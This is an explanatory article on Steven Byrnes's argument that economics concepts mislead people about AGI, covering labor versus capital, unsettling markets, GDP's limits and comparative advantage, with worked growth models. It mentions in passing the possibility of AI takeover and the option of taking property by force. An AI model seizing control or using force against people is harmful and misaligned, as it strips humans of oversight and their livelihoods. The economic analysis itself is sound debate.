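# Steven Byrnes's argument that economics training misleads people about AGI

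## The post and its first argument: is AGI labor or capital?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the whole range of work people do. Economists who try to work out how it would affect wages, prices and growth mostly use concepts developed for an economy of human workers and machines. In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that some of these concepts make people worse at thinking about AGI, though he grants that they are great for most purposes.

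Byrnes is an AI safety researcher, trained as a physicist, who studies the dangers of a future AI that learns the way the human brain does. He wrote the post for a general audience on the social network X and cross-posted it on 21 August 2025 to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Readers there gave it 364 points, and the moderators added it to the site's curated list. Among the economists who commented, some recognized their colleagues in it, while one found it needlessly uncharitable. Byrnes conceded that he might have overdone the sass and said that next time he would replace "dumber" with "worse" in the first sentence.

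The post makes four claims:

- The words "labor" and "capital" lead people to expect AGI to behave like a machine.
- Economics students learn to assume that a market can settle, and the market for AGI cannot.
- GDP growth is a poor gauge of how much a technology changes the world.
- Economics courses dwell on trade that benefits both sides and neglect the option of killing people and taking their property.

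These claims rely on a few textbook ideas. *Labor* is human work used in production. *Capital* is produced goods, such as machines, buildings and software, used to make other things. *The economics of transformative AI* points out that capital and labor have been central to the economy for only about two centuries. *GDP*, or gross domestic product, is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, so it includes a loaf of bread but doesn't count the baker's flour separately. Real GDP adjusts for price changes.

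A market is in *equilibrium* when supply matches demand, and in long-run equilibrium when nothing pushes the price or quantity to change further. Byrnes illustrated this with socks in the discussion of an earlier post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025). If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive for some weeks or months, until manufacturers had built more factories and hired more workers. Then the price would return to roughly its old level, since there is plenty of cotton. It might end up lower, because the unit cost of a product tends to fall as firms make more of it, which economists call an *experience curve*.

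The *lump of labor fallacy* is the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so newcomers must take jobs from the people already there. Economists reject it. When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do, and dense cities are among the richest places on earth. Byrnes agrees and uses the economists' rebuttal as a premise. He thinks it would hold for AGIs as it does for people, and that it conflicts with the experience curve.

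### What Byrnes means by AGI

Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms and electricity, possibly with remotely operated robots, that can do without supervision what ambitious adults do. His examples are founding and running companies, doing research and development, learning new skills, and handling an unfamiliar robot after very little practice.

Most of the post's argument depends on AGI being autonomous. A program that waits for a prompt, answers it and stops is a tool, and economics textbooks deal with tools well. This came up when a LessWrong reader objected that AI could never cope with "friction", the endless small difficulties of doing something in the physical world for the first time. Byrnes replied that ambitious adults cope with friction all the time, so anything that fits his definition of AGI must cope with it too, and the reader withdrew the objection.

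A drawback of the definition is that it settles a good deal by stipulation. Nobody can object that AGI would lack initiative, because an AI without initiative would not count as AGI. Whether and when anyone will build such an AI remains open. Byrnes is over 99% confident that people eventually will and about 90% confident that it will happen in his lifetime. His main reason is that human brains already do everything the definition requires, and they work by the laws of physics.

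Byrnes did not think the AI of 2025 was close to AGI. He wrote that a language model asked to write a business plan, found a company and run it for years as chief executive would "crash and burn". He expected AGI to come from a paradigm that nobody had yet developed, but added that the post's argument does not depend on this.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), published two months later, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. This gives some idea of what agents could do at the time, but the figure does not carry over to later ones.

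The index measures the quality of commissioned work, where a client has already decided that the project is worth paying for and described what they want. An agent can therefore score well without spotting an opportunity, raising money, hiring anyone or getting a firm through a bad year. All the work is remote, so the score provides little evidence about robots. The index also does not test whether an AI can run a company for years, which is Byrnes's own test, so a high score would not show that AGI in his sense had arrived. His argument about labor and capital concerns how such an AI would behave once it existed, and a low score does not weaken it.

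### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the first argument runs as follows.

1. "Labor" and "capital" sort the inputs to production by a superficial difference: whether or not a flesh-and-blood human does the work.
2. People who use the two words for years attach to each a bundle of unspoken expectations about how such things behave.
3. AGI is not human, so it lands under capital. Yet it acts on its own, as workers do and machines do not.
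4. Anyone who files AGI under capital will therefore expect of it what is true of machines, and will often be wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Byrnes clarified when commenters challenged him. He meant the reflexes that people develop over years of studying the economy as it is and has been, not economists' formal models. When people with these reflexes hear a description of AGI, it doesn't match what they think automation looks like, so they conclude that there must be a mistake somewhere.

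Byrnes's example of ordinary capital is the injection-molding machine, which forces molten plastic into a mold. A good comparison on the labor side is a skilled immigrant, who arrives already trained. Three tests distinguish the machine from the immigrant.

| Test | Injection-molding machine | Skilled immigrant | AGI in Byrnes's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it, or the person, start projects unprompted? | No | Yes | Yes |
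| Does work stop without an operator? | Yes, sooner or later | No | No |
| Can a factory make more? | Yes | No | Yes |

AGI would show initiative and work unattended, as the immigrant does, and factories would make its hardware, as they make the molding machine. No existing input combines these traits. Raising and educating a skilled adult takes about two decades, and no amount of money can shorten that to a month. The number of AGIs at work, by contrast, would depend on how fast people or AGIs could make chips and generate power.

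Someone who thinks of AGI only as a machine will misjudge, among other things, how fast it will be adopted. Byrnes had compared AGI to immigrants in an earlier online discussion. If AGI is like other new technologies, we should expect adoption to take decades, because firms have to work out what the technology is good for and reorganize around it. But an educated, enterprising immigrant works out how to be useful without waiting for firms to do it, so someone who starts from that comparison will expect years, months or even weeks. Another participant doubted that the typical immigrant integrates in months, and noted that living on odd jobs is a long way from running an important desk at an investment bank. That is a fair correction to the shortest estimates, but the two comparisons still lead to very different timelines.

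Byrnes extends the same point to the work of fitting AI to a new use, such as a particular industrial design process. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect humans to do this work, while many who expect AGI to grow out of language models say that other AIs will take it over. Byrnes thinks the work will mostly disappear. He argues that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and when one of them wants to take up industrial design, that person learns it without anyone launching a research program to adapt the brain. One AGI design, he argues, could learn new tasks in the same way.

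A second wrong expectation is that AGI will help existing workers. A mechanical digger needs a driver, who earns more than a laborer with a shovel. Economists have learned from generations of such cases that capital makes workers more productive and so, on the whole, helps them. One economist in the LessWrong comments said the profession was "brainwashed" into this view. The lesson holds for machines that need somebody to run them, which AGI by definition does not.

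Treating AGI as labor would also cause errors, though Byrnes's post gives these less attention. Workers do not become obsolete the way equipment does. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht points out that a graphics processor loses value even while it works, because next year's model makes it less desirable, and that investors will want compensation for that loss. The loss is larger when AI improves faster. Anyone who pictured AGI purely as a wave of immigrants would miss this loss, which affects how quickly investors will pay for more AGI.

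### Are the categories at fault, or the habits?

Economists also use the distinction between labor and capital to track who gets paid, and for that purpose it is not superficial, as the first step of the argument calls it. In Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the *labor share* is the part of the economy's income that people receive as wages, roughly 60% for hundreds of years. The rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. An AGI that belongs to a company draws no wage, and whatever it earns goes to the company's owners, so it is correct to count that income as capital income, however much initiative the AGI shows. In the grim precedent of slavery, people worked with all the skill and judgment of free workers, but the law gave what they produced to an owner. What a worker can do doesn't determine who receives the proceeds, so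 "capital" correctly describes where an AGI's income goes for as long as the owner stays in control.

Some of Byrnes's critics replied that economists have richer categories than he allows. A LessWrong user, jmh, accused him of a mostly Marxist reading of "labor" and "capital" and pointed to *human capital*, the economists' term for skill and education regarded as an investment. This concept does blur the line between the two, since a surgeon's training, like a machine, costs money up front and pays a return for decades. But the surgeon cannot sell that training or run a second copy of it in another hospital. AGI's skill would be software, which can be copied at almost no cost, so it would behave more like what growth theorists call an idea. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth, Tamay Besiroglu explains that any number of people can use Python at once without its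 becoming scarce, while each additional occupant of a building leaves less room for the others. By this reasoning, an AGI's algorithms resemble Python, and its chips resemble the building. Human capital accounts for the investment that skill requires but leaves out the copying, which is what makes AGI strange. Even jmh agreed that an economist who could see AI only as capital would have a flawed view.

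Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and one of the people Byrnes criticizes by name, had declined to choose. He wrote that the economics of AI does not fit neatly under an increase in labor supply, capital or total factor productivity (the output that economists cannot trace to the quantity of inputs), and that AI is "some of each of those". This is decent evidence that not every prominent economist classifies AI as capital without thinking about it. Cowen's answer is less useful for reasoning about AGI, because it doesn't specify which expectations to take from which category, and most of the disagreement is about that.

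Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics who agrees with Byrnes and shares his pessimism about AI, would replace the split between capital and labor with one between *hardware*, which does physical work, and *software*, which processes information. Either can be supplied by a human or a machine. In a warehouse, the usual scheme counts a forklift driver as labor, and the forklift and the stock-control program as capital. Growiec's scheme counts the forklift and the driver's hands and feet as hardware, and the program and the driver's judgment as software. If an AI takes over the judgment, it still counts as software. Growiec recommended the same framework in the discussion of *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay that also questions the split between capital and labor.

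His division draws attention to what might hold AGI back. If thinking becomes cheap while physical production stays slow, hardware is the bottleneck. This is harder to see in the old scheme, which counts both robots and algorithms as capital. The division helps less with Byrnes's main worry, because a spam filter and an AGI that runs a company are both software, and he thinks economists overlook the difference between them.

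Formal models are where the question of categories against habits gets something like a test, because there an economist has to write the assumptions down. Take a common textbook equation for output, with exponents chosen to match a labor share of 60%:

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is human labor. With no labor, output is zero, however many machines there are. Double the capital, and an extra worker adds about 32% more to output than before (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). This is the digger and its driver in algebra: capital needs workers and raises their value. Now compare the result that the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches in *We Won't be Missed*, where computing power, or compute, can perform all economically valuable work. In the long run output there becomes linear in compute and labor, which in simplified form is

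Y = aC + bL

where C is compute and a and b are constants. With no human labor at all, output is still aC. Doubling the compute adds nothing to what an extra worker contributes. Compute is a produced good in both the everyday and the textbook sense, so it is capital, and it behaves in almost none of the ways that the first equation would lead one to expect.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, instead treats AGI as labor. He concludes that standard models then "go crazy almost immediately", with economic effects that have no precedent in human history. The two economists thus classified AGI differently, but both arrived at an economy unlike any that has existed, so neither label prevented that conclusion. On growth and wages, the fault lies mainly in the habit of applying the first equation to a technology for which nobody has shown that it holds.

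The categories do carry an assumption, though. Both equations treat an input as something a firm uses, while a person outside the equation decides how much of it to buy and what to make with it. Some textbooks call that person's role entrepreneurship and list it as a further factor of production. Byrnes's first example of what AGI could do is founding and running companies. Such an AGI would choose the inputs as well as serve as one, which neither C nor L allows for.

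## Can the market for AGI settle, and would GDP show the change?

An AGI that looks for its own work also challenges a second textbook idea, that a market disturbed by new supply or demand will settle again. Byrnes made this argument in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* and repeats it more briefly in his August post. He asks what will happen to the prices of chips, electricity and robots once they can together do the work of an ambitious adult. For the sake of argument, he assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, though he finds these assumptions highly dubious.

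### The trilemma

Byrnes starts from two principles that economists have good historical reasons to believe. Principle A, their answer to the lump of labor fallacy, is that new workers find new work, so labor keeps its value. Principle B is that when demand for a product grows, the experience curve and new factories bring its price back to where it was or lower. AGI is both a worker and a manufactured product, so both principles apply, and they give opposite predictions about its price.

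Principle A implies that the price should stay high. Byrnes argues that if a trillion hammers appeared in his town, they would be worth almost nothing because nobody could use that many, whereas a trillion AGIs could keep finding and inventing things to do, in space if they ran out of room on Earth. Principle B implies that the price should fall toward the cost of production. Based on how much calculation a human brain does, Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, and less later.

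Suppose an hour of AGI work sells for $50 and costs 10 cents to supply. Chipmakers and power companies can then make a fortune by expanding, which lowers the price, say to 20 cents. At that price, many projects that nobody would have attempted at $50 are worth doing, and the AGIs themselves look for them, so demand rises. Byrnes pictures the supply and demand curves both shifting rapidly to the right, with the price at any given time depending on which is moving faster. His post doesn't address which that would be, though he told a commenter that he expects a low price. In either case the expansion continues, and he concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year.

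This conflicts with principle C, which is that economies don't behave this way. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because nobody can consistently believe all three principles, and he rejects C.

C has a strong record. In the Asterisk debate, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that American growth has stayed around 2% a year for more than a century. Electricity, the chemical industry and computers each transformed the material world in that time, yet their effects are hard to spot on a chart of growth. Besiroglu replied that none of these inventions could replace workers in general, so the number of workers still grew only as fast as the human population, whereas investment can multiply AI workers much faster. He added that growth did speed up after the industrial revolution, and probably after the invention of farming. His reply explains why C has held for a century and why AGI might end it.

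To suggest how fast the expansion might go, Byrnes imagines an autonomous factory that uses sunlight and common materials to build a copy of itself, after which the two build two more. He writes that biology textbooks discuss such things, though economics textbooks don't. A cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives on sunlight, is a self-copying factory that can double in a day. Humanity is a slower example, having grown from a few thousand individuals to eight billion.

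A colony that doubled daily for a year would grow by a factor of about 10^110, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so every real colony soon runs short of something. The comparison is good evidence that machinery can copy itself quickly without rare ingredients, but much weaker evidence about the first factories run by AGIs, which would depend on today's long supply chains.

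### A model with clearing prices and endless growth

A small growth model helps to separate what is right in this argument from what is loosely worded. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let output be

Y = B × K^α × (L + M)^(1−α)

where K is ordinary capital such as equipment and buildings, L is the number of human workers, M is the number of AGI workers and B is general productivity. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters relative to work. Adding L and M together means that an AGI worker does exactly what a human worker does. Each AGI worker costs c units of output to build. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, present essentially the same model, with robots in place of AGI workers.

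1. Once M far exceeds L, the human workers hardly affect the total, and Y ≈ B × K^α × M^(1−α).
2. Investors compare returns. One unit of output spent on equipment adds αY/K to production, and one unit spent on AGI workers adds (1−α)Y/(cM). They shift their money until the two are equal, which happens when cM/K = (1−α)/α. With α = 1/3, two-thirds of all investment is in AGI workers and one-third in equipment.
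3. Let W = K + cM be accumulated investment. Then K = αW and M = (1−α)W/c, and substituting these gives Y = B × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^−(1−α) × W. Output is proportional to W.
4. If owners reinvest a share s of output, the growth rate before depreciation is sY/W. This is proportional to c^−(1−α), and it does not decline as the economy gets bigger.
5. Competition sets a worker's pay at what one more worker adds to output, (1−α)Y/M, which equals (1−α) × B × (K/M)^α. Since K/M = αc/(1−α), pay is proportional to c^α.

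If the cost of an AGI worker falls a thousandfold and α = 1/3, growth becomes 1000^(2/3) = 100 times faster and pay becomes 1000^(1/3) = 10 times lower. Pay falls because each worker, human or AGI, has a thousandth as much equipment to work with. But an AGI worker that costs a thousandth as much and earns a tenth as much pays back its cost 100 times sooner, so the incentive to build another is stronger than before. The appendix to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar effect in a closely related model, where adding AI capital that perfectly replaces labor lowers both the wage and the AI capital's own earnings.

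Markets clear at every moment in this model. Every worker has a job at the going wage, and investors buy every AGI worker that anyone builds, yet the quantities never stop growing. Principles A and B both hold in part. As long as the cost c doesn't change, the wage stays the same however many AGI workers there are, which is consistent with A. When c falls, the wage falls too, as B would suggest, but by much less than c, so the expansion speeds up.

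Economists have published larger models with the same combination. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define equilibrium as a state in which the labor and capital markets clear. In their simulations of full automation within five or twenty years, growth is about ten times faster than under business as usual, and wages collapse.

The fall in pay is less certain than the growth. The prediction depends on general productivity, B, staying fixed, but cheap AGI researchers would presumably raise it. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, with α = 1/3, pay falls only if the cost of AGI workers falls more than three times as fast as general productivity rises. They also show that wages can rise rapidly if humans and machines are close but imperfect substitutes. Byrnes's definition of AGI mostly rules that out, except where the customer wants a human. Comparative advantage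 guarantees only that pay stays above zero, which may not be enough to live on.

### Objections and replies

One reader of the August post objected that a market is in equilibrium whenever supply matches demand at the current price, and that economists are used to equilibria that move. Byrnes thought he and the reader differed more in emphasis than in content. He had already explained in the January discussion that by "equilibration" he meant a process that comes to rest, as the sock market does once the new factories open. If the supply of AGI stopped changing, demand would settle, and if demand stopped changing, supply would settle, but both keep changing.

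Byrnes is right that there is no resting point, but his statement that there is no equilibrium is wrong in the usual sense of "equilibrium". Growth theorists use the standard term *balanced growth path* for an economy in which everything expands at a steady rate. The habit that Byrnes criticizes probably comes from the supply-and-demand diagram of introductory courses, where a curve shifts once and stops.

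Another commenter asked in the January thread what units the price was in. A chip's price can stay high as a fraction of what the chip can earn while falling as a fraction of the whole economy, so A and B need not conflict. A third commenter observed that "high" and "low" only mean anything relative to other goods, and that human pay could plummet by some measure while the prices of manufactured goods fell even further. Byrnes basically agreed, provided that people still owned capital and the law still protected them.

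In the growth model, whether human pay rises or falls depends on the unit used to measure it. After c falls a thousandfold, a day's pay buys a tenth as much output as before but covers 100 times as large a share of the cost of building an AGI worker. The first figure is the important one for someone with rent to pay. The growth result doesn't depend on the unit, because it concerns the number of AGIs and machines.

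Limits on physical inputs are a more serious objection. Clancy compared innovation to an assembly line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. If machines did half the tasks instantly and everyone who used to do them retrained for the other half, progress would only double in speed. But he agreed that automating every task would remove this limit, and the AGI Byrnes describes can do every task. The remaining limits are chips, energy, raw materials, and experiments that have to happen one after another.

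Byrnes doubts that any material would stay scarce for long, because he thinks people or AGIs would design around any component that ran short. He points out that brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, and that there is plenty of open land for solar cells. The reader who had raised the problem agreed that it was solvable, but expected a large redesign to involve a lot of work that has to be done in sequence, so the important question was how fast the inputs could grow. Byrnes conceded that the loop won't reach infinity instantly, but still expects it to go far beyond anything in economic history.

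Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. They then add a fixed resource, which they call land, to the fully automated economy and give it a 5% share of income. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about 1.5 times when capital's share is a third. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth rises from about 1.5% to 20% a year.

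That would be astonishing, but it is well short of Byrnes's figure. Sustained growth of 100% would need technology to improve by about 5% a year. Growth could be faster before land becomes scarce, but not for long. If energy use doubled every year, it would match all the sunlight reaching the ground in a little over twelve years. Byrnes's argument therefore needs something like the swarms of solar collectors he describes around the sun, or the explosion would be brief. Scarcity does not protect workers either. In Korinek and Suh's version with fixed resources, growth eventually stagnates and wages still collapse.

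The remaining objection is about who would buy all this output. jmh, the critic who had brought up human capital, appealed to Say's law, the principle that people pay for goods with what they earn by producing other goods. jmh argued that demand for AGI has to be backed by resources, and asked where those would come from. Byrnes asked how Say's law applies to a growing human population, in which both demand and production rise, and proposed replacing "humans" with "AGIs" in the answer.

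A critic responded that humans consume things for their own sake, and it is unclear what an AI would want. Byrnes answered that plenty of people spend their money on projects instead of pleasures. Jeff Bezos dreamed of rockets as a child, founded Amazon, and now puts about $2 billion a year into the space company Blue Origin. An AGI could pursue a cure for cancer in the same way. The critic objected that if every listed company announced it was spending all its money on rockets, the stock market would crash, because investors expect a return.

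The growth model partly supports Byrnes. In the model, the buyers are the owners who reinvest, and AGIs don't need to enjoy anything. But growth stops if owners reinvest nothing, so it still depends on someone wanting the future output. Trammell and Korinek find that, with steadily improving technology and standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving does not fall fast enough to prevent ever-faster growth.

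Byrnes ended this exchange by supposing that, where slavery was legal, national accounts would have treated an enslaved farmworker's food like fuel for a tractor, as a cost of producing the wheat. If the worker's legal status then changed and nothing else did, the same food would count as final consumption and GDP would jump. He would rather ask what the AGIs and the humans are physically doing.

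### What GDP would miss

In the third argument of the August post, Byrnes claims that the world could change beyond recognition every month without especially high GDP growth. If a new technology is cheap while regulation keeps other sectors expensive, it may add little to GDP however much it changes. He therefore objects to using forecasts of GDP growth to judge whether AGI will be a big deal.

Suppose an economy spends $1 of every $100 on design work, at $1 a unit, and $99 on housing, hospitals and other things. Over ten years, AI cuts the price of design to 1 cent a unit, and people buy 100 times as much of it. Building rules and licensing keep everything else the same, so total spending is still $100. Growth in real GDP depends on which prices statisticians use. At the old prices, GDP almost doubles, from $100 to $199, while at the new prices it rises 1%, from $99.01 to $100. The usual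 method links many short comparisons, each at the prices of its own time, and gives growth of about 5% over the decade, or half a percentage point a year.

John Wentworth's essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* concludes that real GDP mainly measures the goods that technology has changed least, because a good counts for little in the total once its price collapses.

Statisticians do try to account for improvements in products. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes "hedonic" adjustment, which treats a computer as a bundle of characteristics and tracks the price of a constant bundle. The official price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, though buyers' bills did not fall by that much. The data also have gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (August 2026) that official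 figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

The reader who had defended moving equilibria also accepted that GDP leaves out Wikipedia and housework, but argued that AGI would have to transform many industries to transform the world, and that this would show up in real GDP. The example supports this if the hundredfold improvement reaches goods that make up half of all spending and keep that share. Real GDP then grows tenfold in ten years, or about 26% a year, which nobody would overlook. The argument holds as long as people keep spending on the transformed goods, and Phil Trammell's work examines why they might not.

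Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, starts by defining real GDP growth as the average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending. This average tracks well-being if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget the same way however rich they are. But nobody's budget stays the same at every level of wealth, since a starving person spends nearly everything on food and Elon Musk does not. Trammell thinks the familiar problems with free software and home cooking could be fixed in principle, but this one could not.

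In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had otherwise, and music as well, so they are better off. But as food becomes abundant, they shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls from 5% toward 1%. If the quartets later vanish, real GDP falls and ends up lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though the amount of food is the same. Trammell concluded in an interview with Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, said he would still call it one, since work in physics also depends on the path taken, though he thought the difference was only a matter of wording.

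Something similar could happen after full automation. Anyone can already have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, and because they are free, they add nothing to GDP. Readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell builds a model in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but spending keeps shifting to goods that are still scarce, and measured growth stays constant.

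He does not predict this outcome. If machines automate everything, his central guess is that growth peaks at six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate, partly because an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests robots could too. But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human company, keeps measured growth below ten times its current rate. When he adds the cases in which automation is complete and measured growth still stays low, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate.

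This weakens the trilemma. Principle C is a generalization about measured GDP, so A, B and C can all be true if the number of AGIs can grow explosively without measured GDP doing the same. Ten times today's growth is roughly 30% a year, well below the "far more than 100%" that Byrnes derives from A and B. By Trammell's odds, C has at least an even chance of remaining true after AGI arrives.

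## Comparative advantage, human wages and the option of force

Most people live on what they earn, even in a fast-growing economy, and the AGI that Byrnes describes could do every job they do. Economists often answer the worry that people will lose their income with *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo formalized in 1817. It rests on *opportunity cost*, which is what you give up by using a resource for one purpose instead of its best alternative. You have a comparative advantage in a task if your opportunity cost of doing it is lower than someone else's, even if that person is better than you at everything. Unless two producers have exactly the same relative strengths, each has a comparative advantage in something, and both can gain by dividing the work.

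In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every conceivable task. He argues that people could keep well-paid jobs anyway, because compute is always limited and human brains don't use any. In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. But using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient.

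Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, writes the rule as an inequality in which firms use a person for a task when w/L < c/A. Here w is the hourly wage, L is how much of the task a person does in an hour, c is the price of an hour of AI, and A is how much of the task the AI does in that hour. As AI improves, demand for compute rises and demand for labor falls, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are cheaper than AI for at least one task.

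### Who does which job, and for how much

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person has the comparative advantage in cooking. If the person switches from writing to cooking for an hour, the AI can cook two fewer meals, which frees 0.04 hours, enough for four reports. The person writes one fewer report, so the economy gains three reports overall.

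Nobody will pay more for the person's two meals than 0.04 AI-hours would cost. Hendrickson's inequality gives the same limit, since w/2 < c/50 means w < 0.04c. The dollar value of this limit depends on the price of an AI-hour.

| Price of an AI-hour | Highest hourly pay for writing reports | Highest hourly pay for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.004 |
| $500 | $5 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $40 |

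Cooking pays four times as much as writing in every row, so it is the person's best job, as comparative advantage implies. But comparative advantage doesn't affect which row we end up in. If an hour of AGI cost $0.10, which is more than Byrnes expects, someone who cooked for 2,000 hours a year would earn $8. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same distinction between who does a task and what it pays, and notes that a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet.

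Prices would fall too. If AI labor cost ten cents an hour, the labor in a meal would cost 0.2 cents, so a person could still pay for the labor in two meals with an hour of cooking. The prices of ingredients, rent and fuel may not fall as much, because AIs also need land and energy. Someone could live on $8 a year only if those became nearly free as well. Hendrickson grants that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone lived at subsistence, but he expects low wages to encourage people to invent new tasks for human workers.

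Even the $8 wage assumes that employing someone costs nothing beyond the wage. In the discussion of *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes answers the comparative advantage argument with the example of a moody seven-year-old. An office or high-tech factory would pay good money to keep the child out, because he would only mess things up. Similarly, if the AI had to spend 0.05 hours supervising a cook who saved it 0.04 hours, the owner wouldn't want the cook even for free.

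Horses are the usual precedent cited against the argument from comparative advantage. They presumably had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived, yet by 1960 the number of horses in the United States was 85% below its peak, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Maxwell Tabarrok, who had argued that AGI would not make human labor worthless, responded to this objection in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He writes that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at every task, whereas an AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that they own the AIs, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make.

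Imperfect substitution doesn't protect wages by itself. The AI in the example is 100 times as good as the person at reports but only 25 times as good at meals, yet the person can still end up earning $8 a year. Tabarrok agrees that wages could fall if AI made the things people produce abundant enough, and he calls his own argument plausible but "not a mathematical deduction".

One of Byrnes's readers doubted that engines had been equally superior to horses at everything, and thought they replaced horses largely because factories could make more of them. AI workers would have the same advantage over people, since starting up another one takes about 20 minutes. Another reader pointed out that a person needs roughly 100 watts to stay alive. If a better AI runs on 10 watts, the same power could run ten of them. These objections are important because arguments from comparative advantage usually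 assume a fixed number of workers.

### How scarce would compute stay?

Smith replies that abundance makes no difference. A richer society finds more uses for AI, which raises the opportunity cost of using it for any but the most valuable ones. But the gigaflop in his example keeps earning $2,000 only as long as nobody can make another for much less. If a gigaflop costs $10 to make, chipmakers will keep making them until AI handles both the engineering and the medical appointments. An AI appointment then costs about $10, and a human doctor who achieves a fifth as much can charge about $2.

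Byrnes made a related point to a reader who agreed with him that human labor would lose its value. He imagined a witch whose spell destroyed almost every chip and let people make only one new chip a day. Compute would then be extremely expensive, and hiring people would make sense. The reader had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI would be cheap. Byrnes also expects this, but he recognizes that it is the point in dispute.

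Smith says that good jobs are possible, not guaranteed, and that the limit on AI must not also apply to people. Energy doesn't meet this condition, because if owners could turn any amount of it into compute, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Smith calls it an open question whether governments would have to step in. He thinks compute could stay scarce for reasons other than energy, because the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. When he reposted the essay two years later, he described it as a case for some legal limit on data centers.

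However, the price of a computation is different from that of a factory. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a May 2026 article that also relies on compute being scarce, reports that running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, became 280 times cheaper between 2022 and 2024. The article predicts a slowdown, because transistor gates can shrink only about another 140-fold before they are as narrow as a carbon atom. That limits how small transistors can get, but not how many chips can be made. Growing demand could keep compute expensive for years while factories catch up, but competition should eventually bring its price down toward the cost of making it.

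### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo works out where wages end up if compute keeps growing. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human work, Q is the compute assigned to the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Since α can be very large, automating a task may be possible without being worth the expense.

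Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes enormously valuable. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are likely examples. He calls other work *supplementary* because growth can continue without more of it, and suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

In the long run compute does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If only people produced energy, its output would barely grow while everything else multiplied, and its price would rise until it paid to use compute there as well. Ricardo's theory doesn't imply that AGI would leave some of this work entirely to humans, because it doesn't require both partners to specialize completely. When one partner is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the AIs in the example would if human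 cooks couldn't feed everyone.

A worker whose job compute can also do is then worth the compute they save:

wage = A × α

Here A is the output gained from one more unit of compute, and α is the amount of compute needed to replace the worker in their most compute-intensive task. For the cook, α is 0.04 AI-hours. People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise automating the work would be worthwhile.

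Output keeps growing with compute but wages don't, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. If replacing a person takes 10^18 operations a second, the top of his range for a human brain, eight billion people would receive less than one part in 10^26 of total income.

A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI. Some workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources as efficiently as it can.

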